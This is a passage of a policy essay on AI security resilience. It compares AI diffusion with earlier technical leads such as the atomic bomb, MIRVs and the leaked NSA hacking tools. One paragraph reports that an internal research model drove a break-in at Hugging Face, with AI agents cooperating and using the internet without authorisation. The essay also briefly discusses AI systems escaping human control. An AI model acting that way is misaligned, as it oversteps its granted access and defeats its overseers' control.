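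Glasswing's partners therefore probably had between four and seven months before a similar model was openly available to attackers. That was enough time for Mozilla to fix hundreds of bugs, but not for maintainers to clear their backlog. Stronger models may also find flaws that Mythos Preview missed, and defenders would then have to start again before finishing the previous round. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that progress in frontier AI changes the risks for every organisation.

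### The case for putting resilience first

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want resilience to become central to AI policy. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think society can rely on aligning models or stopping their spread. They want a broad set of defences and call resilience the "most neglected component" today.

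They think many AI executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, make the mistake of treating technical progress as nearly the only thing that matters. In their view, people and organisations change more slowly than AI does, which limits how fast AI can transform society. Slowing AI can gain valuable time, but they would use it to reform institutions rather than preserve them as they are.

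Kapoor and Narayanan set out the security argument in more detail in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software many unusual inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzers have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them too, and had better access to the systems they were testing. The precedent is encouraging, but Mythos Preview can also turn the flaws it finds into working attacks, which a fuzzer doesn't do.

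Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect an easy transition. In the internet's early years, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think schools, hospitals and small government agencies will be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks, and they call Glasswing important but insufficient. They want governments to pay for security testing at these institutions and reward experts who find flaws.

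Slow organisations are a problem for this strategy too. A hospital must find money, test updates and train staff before AI makes it safer, while an attacker can skip these steps, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. If organisations adapt slowly, m is low where society most needs it to be high. That is a strong reason to start early, but it also makes a buffer of a few months less likely to be enough.

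Governments have other reasons to neglect resilience. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that investment falls short because the benefits are spread across society while the burden falls on a few. For example, a volunteer who gives up a weekend to fix a software library makes millions of strangers safer. Kapoor and Narayanan add that resilience needs new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order.

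A country can build resilience while racing for a lead in AI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for making resilience a core part of a competitive national AI strategy. A government can, for example, pay for both better hospital security and faster AI development. But if racing brings new capabilities sooner, defenders have less time to prepare for each one.

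### Threats that could overwhelm defences

Some attacks may cost far less than any defence against them. Commey gives the example of drones in Ukraine, which at first helped the weaker side and later forced both sides to buy expensive countermeasures. Hacking may have a similar imbalance, since an attacker needs only one weak point while a defender has to secure a whole network. AISI estimated the model costs for one long simulated attack at $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Those prices leave out the attacker's labour and the cost of getting into a real target, but the cost of the AI itself probably won't deter many people.

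Defenders have an advantage of their own in software, because one repair to a shared library can protect everyone who installs it. Developers can also use AI to catch flaws before they release a program. Anthropic expects this to make software much safer eventually, but warns of a dangerous period while people find flaws faster than they patch them.

Nobody can patch a human body the way developers patch software, and a new vaccine may take too long. Kapoor and Narayanan propose blocking a biological attack at its physical steps, such as getting the materials. That helps as long as those steps stay difficult. For a threat with no workable defence at any step, withholding the capability is the better option. Toner accepts limited restrictions of this kind, but they only postpone the problem unless somebody uses the time to find a defence.

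Several new threats could also arrive together. If defenders had a 52% chance of a head start against each of three independent threats, they would have only a 14% chance of a head start against all three. In practice the chance could be lower, since the same agencies and experts might have to handle every threat. Toner herself says she wouldn't like society's chances if several kinds of misuse, economic disruption and a geopolitical crisis all came within a few years.

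Some preparations help against many threats. A hospital that can run without its computers is better prepared for any cyberattack, and disease monitoring can detect natural outbreaks as well as engineered ones. Toner still thinks that using each buffer well is a better focus than restricting access. But if the main problem is that threats come too quickly, slowing AI development would help more than another defensive programme. Pacing and resilience therefore work well together, since slower progress leaves more time to patch software or build vaccine capacity.

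Resilience is weakest against an AI system that nobody controls. Toner points out that society has long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in human hands but none with machines more capable than people. Such a system could look for gaps in the defences and might keep improving while defenders worked.

Defences can still help against less capable systems. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in found that an internal research model was the main driver, and that AI agents had worked together and used the internet without authorisation. Hugging Face was still able to reconstruct the attack and identify the stolen or exposed credentials. Bernardi and colleagues also apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which people increasingly rely on AI to make decisions. A society could respond by keeping people able to do the work themselves and to reverse bad decisions.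 These examples offer little reassurance about a superintelligence, which might not leave anyone time to recover.

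## What happened to earlier technical leads

Governments have faced the decision of what to do with a technical lead that rivals might soon erase. Four American cases are well documented: the atomic bomb, biological weapons, missiles with several warheads, and hacking tools that leaked in 2017. In each case, a government rather than a company held the lead.

| | Expected lead | Actual lead | What the United States did with it | Did the prospect of diffusion bring restraint? |
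|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Three or four years (scientists), 20 years or more (some officials) | Four years | Built more bombs while proposing international control | No |
| Biological weapons | No known forecast | Unclear, because the United States gave it up | Ended its programme | In Washington, perhaps; in Moscow, no |
| Missiles with several warheads | Until at least 1977, in number of warheads | About four years to the first Soviet deployment | Deployed them and kept them out of the 1972 limits | No |
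| Hacking tools | No known forecast | Partly over by 2016 | Kept the software flaw for its own use | No |

### The atomic monopoly

In June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, scientists working on the American bomb sent a warning to the Secretary of War. Their warning, *the "Franck Report"* (1945), named after the physicist James Franck, rejects two ways for the United States to stay safe without an agreement: keeping the bomb secret, and building so many that nobody would dare attack.

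Secrecy would fail because physicists in other countries already knew the basic science, and Soviet scientists could retrace the American work within a few years. Buying up the world's uranium wouldn't help, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and almost certainly had some of its own. A larger stockpile of atomic bombs wouldn't prevent a surprise attack either, and a rival that feared being outgunned might be more tempted to strike first.

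The scientists guessed that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the head start, and eight or ten to catch up fully if the United States kept working hard. They wanted an international agreement with real controls, which could mean either rationing uranium ore or tracking every pound of it. If that failed, they thought the country might have to scatter its industry and city populations so widely that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking. This was an early proposal for resilience, and the country might have only as long as its head start lasted to carry it out.

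Their first forecast was very good. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on August 29, 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. According to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had predicted it would take 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviet Union would never build one.

Intelligence analysts were closer, but their estimates got worse with time. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces these estimates through the archives. In October 1946 the analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest, and they repeated this estimate five days before the Soviet test.

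The analysts had relied too much on estimates of Soviet uranium supplies. The United States and its allies controlled most of the high-grade ore, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little it could use. An informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping out 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work, and the quantity implied that Soviet plants might be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But the analysts trusted the geology and concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly. People who judge a Chinese lab mainly by the chips it can buy could make a similar mistake.

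The analysts also based their timetable on the American project. Steury points out that the Soviet Union had help the Americans never had, including published information, espionage, captured German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb could work.

The scientists' second forecast was much too short. The Soviet Union had a bomb after four years but remained far behind in numbers long afterwards. Richard Nixon later recalled that the United States had ten times as many weapons during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which he thought made it "no contest". Kieninger (2016) writes in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* that the two countries approached parity only around 1969. The American lead in numbers therefore lasted more than 20 years, which supports those who say a leader can stay ahead even though each advance leaks.

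### Why the monopoly did not produce an agreement

The United States tried to negotiate while it was ahead. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer among its advisers, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, the authority would have owned all fissile material, because the committee doubted that inspectors could police national programmes. The plan also required sharing information, and the committee's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Oppenheimer, 1946) concedes that any knowledge passed to another country could speed up a rival effort to build the bomb.

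Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June, added penalties for violations and ruled out any veto over them. The original report had deliberately avoided both subjects, according to *The Manhattan Project*. Under the plan, the United States would eliminate its bombs only once the authority could ensure that no other state could build one (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Moscow wanted the bomb banned first. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted on December 31, 1946, objecting that the plan didn't prohibit the bomb. Its veto in the Security Council blocked the plan, which the Department of Energy considers to have been dead by early 1947.

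The order of the steps was an obstacle, since the Soviet Union would have had to give up its programme while the United States still had bombs. But a better order might not have saved the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on Stalin's files, which show that he followed the talks closely and approved a Soviet proposal for international inspection. In August 1945 he had also started a crash programme to build the bomb. Andrei Gromyko, who had put the Soviet case at the United Nations, said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't either.

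The Franck Report was right that secrecy would fail, but the international agreement on nuclear weapons it called for didn't follow. The expected spread of the technology made an agreement seem more necessary to the American scientists, but it also made one less attractive to Stalin, who had little reason to accept a permanent second place when the Soviet Union could expect to catch up.

### Giving up biological weapons

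In November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would end all its offensive biological weapons programmes. A few months later he extended the decision to toxins, partly because of Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had briefed senators in April 1969. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* is about Meselson's role. In *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, Meselson argues that a country as powerful as the United States could do a lot to restrain or encourage such weapons elsewhere.

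There was also a more self-interested argument for giving up biological weapons. They are cheap compared with nuclear ones, so a country that pioneered them would show weaker states how to threaten it. Tucker, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, thinks it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb". Secret American field trials had shown that these weapons could kill on a huge scale. In Tucker's account, giving them up misleadingly signalled to other governments that they had little military use. Tucker also thinks criticism of the Vietnam War, where American forces were spraying toxic herbicides, probably influenced Nixon. Fear that the weapons would spread may therefore have been only one of several reasons for giving them up.

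The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons, but it had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow didn't admit to the programme until 1992.

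This is the best of the four precedents for holding back a particular dangerous ability, such as expert help with making viruses, but a much weaker one for slowing AI as a whole. Nixon gave up a weapon that no large industry depended on and that the armed forces could do without because they had nuclear weapons.

The convention also survived two decades of Soviet cheating partly because the secret programme never gave Moscow a decisive advantage, such as a way to disable the American nuclear arsenal. An AI treaty without inspections would be far more dangerous if a secret AI programme could give its owner that kind of advantage.

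### Missiles with several warheads

In the 1960s American engineers learned to put several nuclear warheads on one missile and send each to a different target. The military called these warheads MIRVs, for multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles. They were a cheap way to add firepower and overwhelm the missile defences that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. The first test took place in August 1968, and the missiles entered service in 1970.

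Many officials expected the Soviet Union to copy American MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. Gerard Smith, who led the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, proposed in 1969 that both countries stop where they were, with no missile defences and no MIRVs. His agency calculated that by 1978 about 400 large Soviet missiles could carry eight accurate warheads each, giving the Soviet Union 3,200 warheads to aim at about 1,000 American missile silos. The technology would eventually help the Soviet Union more than the United States, because the biggest Soviet missiles could carry more.

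A ban on MIRVs also had to come before countries finished testing them, because satellites and radar could probably detect a test flight, but nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile carried. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven MIRV tests on its Minuteman missiles and had scheduled 21 more over the next year. Limits on AI have a similar problem, since inspectors can find a large training run more easily than they can find copies of the finished model.

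Nixon forbade Smith to offer the freeze. Kieninger describes how the White House, under pressure from Congress, then offered a ban in 1970 that it expected the Soviet Union to refuse. The proposal required on-site inspections, which Moscow had always rejected. It would also have banned testing and deployment but allowed production, which favoured the United States because it had already tested its MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not. Moscow responded by proposing a ban on production and deployment that allowed the testing it still needed to do.

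The agreement of May 1972 therefore limited missiles but not warheads. The Soviet Union could have more missiles, but by the White House's count the United States would have about 5,900 warheads to the Soviet Union's 3,700. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told senators that the American lead in warheads would last for the five years of the agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs.

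The Soviet Union began putting multiple warheads on its land-based missiles in 1974, adding about 500 warheads a year. Starting from 3,700, it would have had fewer than 5,900 in 1977, so Kissinger's narrow prediction may have been right. The bigger mistake was treating the number of warheads as what mattered. A missile with several warheads can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, but a single incoming warhead can destroy that missile and all the warheads on it. Once both countries had such missiles, each had more reason to fire first in a crisis.

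In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had thought through the implications of "a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. In *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016), Michael Krepon finds this hard to believe and argues that everyone involved knew what would happen. The Senate had voted 72 to 6 for an immediate suspension of new offensive and defensive deployments. *Kissinger the Revisionist* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) accuses Kissinger of ignoring the Senate's concern.

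Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, defended the decision in 1985, writing that MIRVs were the only feasible answer to the Soviet build-up because Congress wouldn't pay for more missiles. Krepon notes that Soviet factories were turning out 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the talks. William Hyland, a close colleague of Kissinger, thought that the failure to ban MIRVs had harmed American security, but doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have persuaded the Pentagon, and then Moscow, to accept a ban. Smith never got to propose his freeze, so nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted it.

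Smith warned that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Anthropic objects to a limit on perplexity for much the same reason.

These negotiations also count against Anthropic's view that a large lead would make China more willing to cooperate, though not decisively. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when it had no bomb. In 1964 it rejected an American proposal to freeze missile numbers, which would have kept it behind, and Kieninger writes that its leaders wanted to negotiate only after reaching parity. The two countries agreed to the first limits in 1972, when they were nearly level. But by then the Vietnam War had also made a faster arms race hard for Washington to afford, so parity may not have been the main reason for the deal.

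### The hacking tools that leaked

The US National Security Agency (NSA) found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a hacking tool to exploit it, according to Fortune (2017). If the agency had told Microsoft at once, the company could have fixed the flaw, but the tool would have stopped working on updated computers. Nobody outside the government knows how long the agency expected to be the only one with the tool. The Hill's *WH* reported in December 2017 that the NSA had still not confirmed the tools were its own.

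A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a collection of the tools on April 14, 2017. On May 12, somebody used them to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom. Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is 'Directly Responsible' for the WannaCry Cyber* (2017) reports that the US government blamed North Korea and put the damage in the billions of dollars.

Britain, one of America's closest intelligence partners, was hit hard. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the attack had disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run England's public hospitals and other health services. Staff went back to pen and paper, five emergency departments sent some patients elsewhere, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The disruption would have been worse if a security researcher hadn't found a way to switch the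 program off that evening.

Defenders already had a fix. The health service's technology agency had sent alerts in March and April telling organisations to install it, but had no power to make them. Most of the infected machines ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported, but their owners hadn't updated them. The agency had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and all of them had failed. Organisations usually take so long to install patches that many hospitals would probably have been exposed even if they had updated at the usual speed.

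The NSA had also lost part of its lead before the leak. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that a hacking group had some of the same tools at least a year earlier, and CERT-EU (2019) identifies the group as Chinese. Nobody has established how it got them. CBS News reported that, judging by Symantec's technical evidence, the group may have watched the NSA use the tools and copied what it saw, in which case the NSA lost part of its lead by using them.

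The Shadow Brokers released the NSA's hacking tools to everyone at the same time, while the NSA still had its own copies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to thieves stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. That comparison understates the danger, because a stolen missile can be fired only once and its owner can discover the theft by counting the missiles that are left.

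The case supports keeping a dangerous capability secret only if its owner can protect it and defenders use the time this gives them well. It doesn't show that governments should disclose every flaw they find. Intelligence agencies rarely publicise the attacks they prevent, so outsiders see the damage from a leak but little of what the tools achieved before it.

### How far the cases carry over to AI

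These four cases can't settle whether a country should race for a lead in AI. People who study how technology spreads tend to choose technologies that spread, and lasting leads make less memorable stories. The United States, for instance, put stealth aircraft into service in the early 1980s and stayed ahead in them for decades. The cases also aren't independent, since three involve the same two Cold War rivals. And each happened only once, so historians can argue about what a ban on MIRVs would have done but can't test it.

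Earlier technical leads differ most from AI in what a follower needs besides knowledge. Stalin's scientists had stolen designs and knew that the bomb worked, but they still needed mines and reactors, and the work took four years. The attackers behind WannaCry got their tool for free and needed four weeks. AI resembles both cases. Building the next frontier model is more like building a bomb, because a Chinese lab that reads about an American method still has to find the chips and run the training. A group that downloads finished weights is closer to the WannaCry attackers, although it needs some chips to run the model.

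So the atomic case is a better guide to competition between countries at the frontier, and the 2017 leak is a better guide to misuse of existing models. Even for misuse, the comparison is too optimistic in one respect. WannaCry used a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, so updated computers were safe from it, but a capable AI model can look for new flaws after defenders have fixed the old ones.
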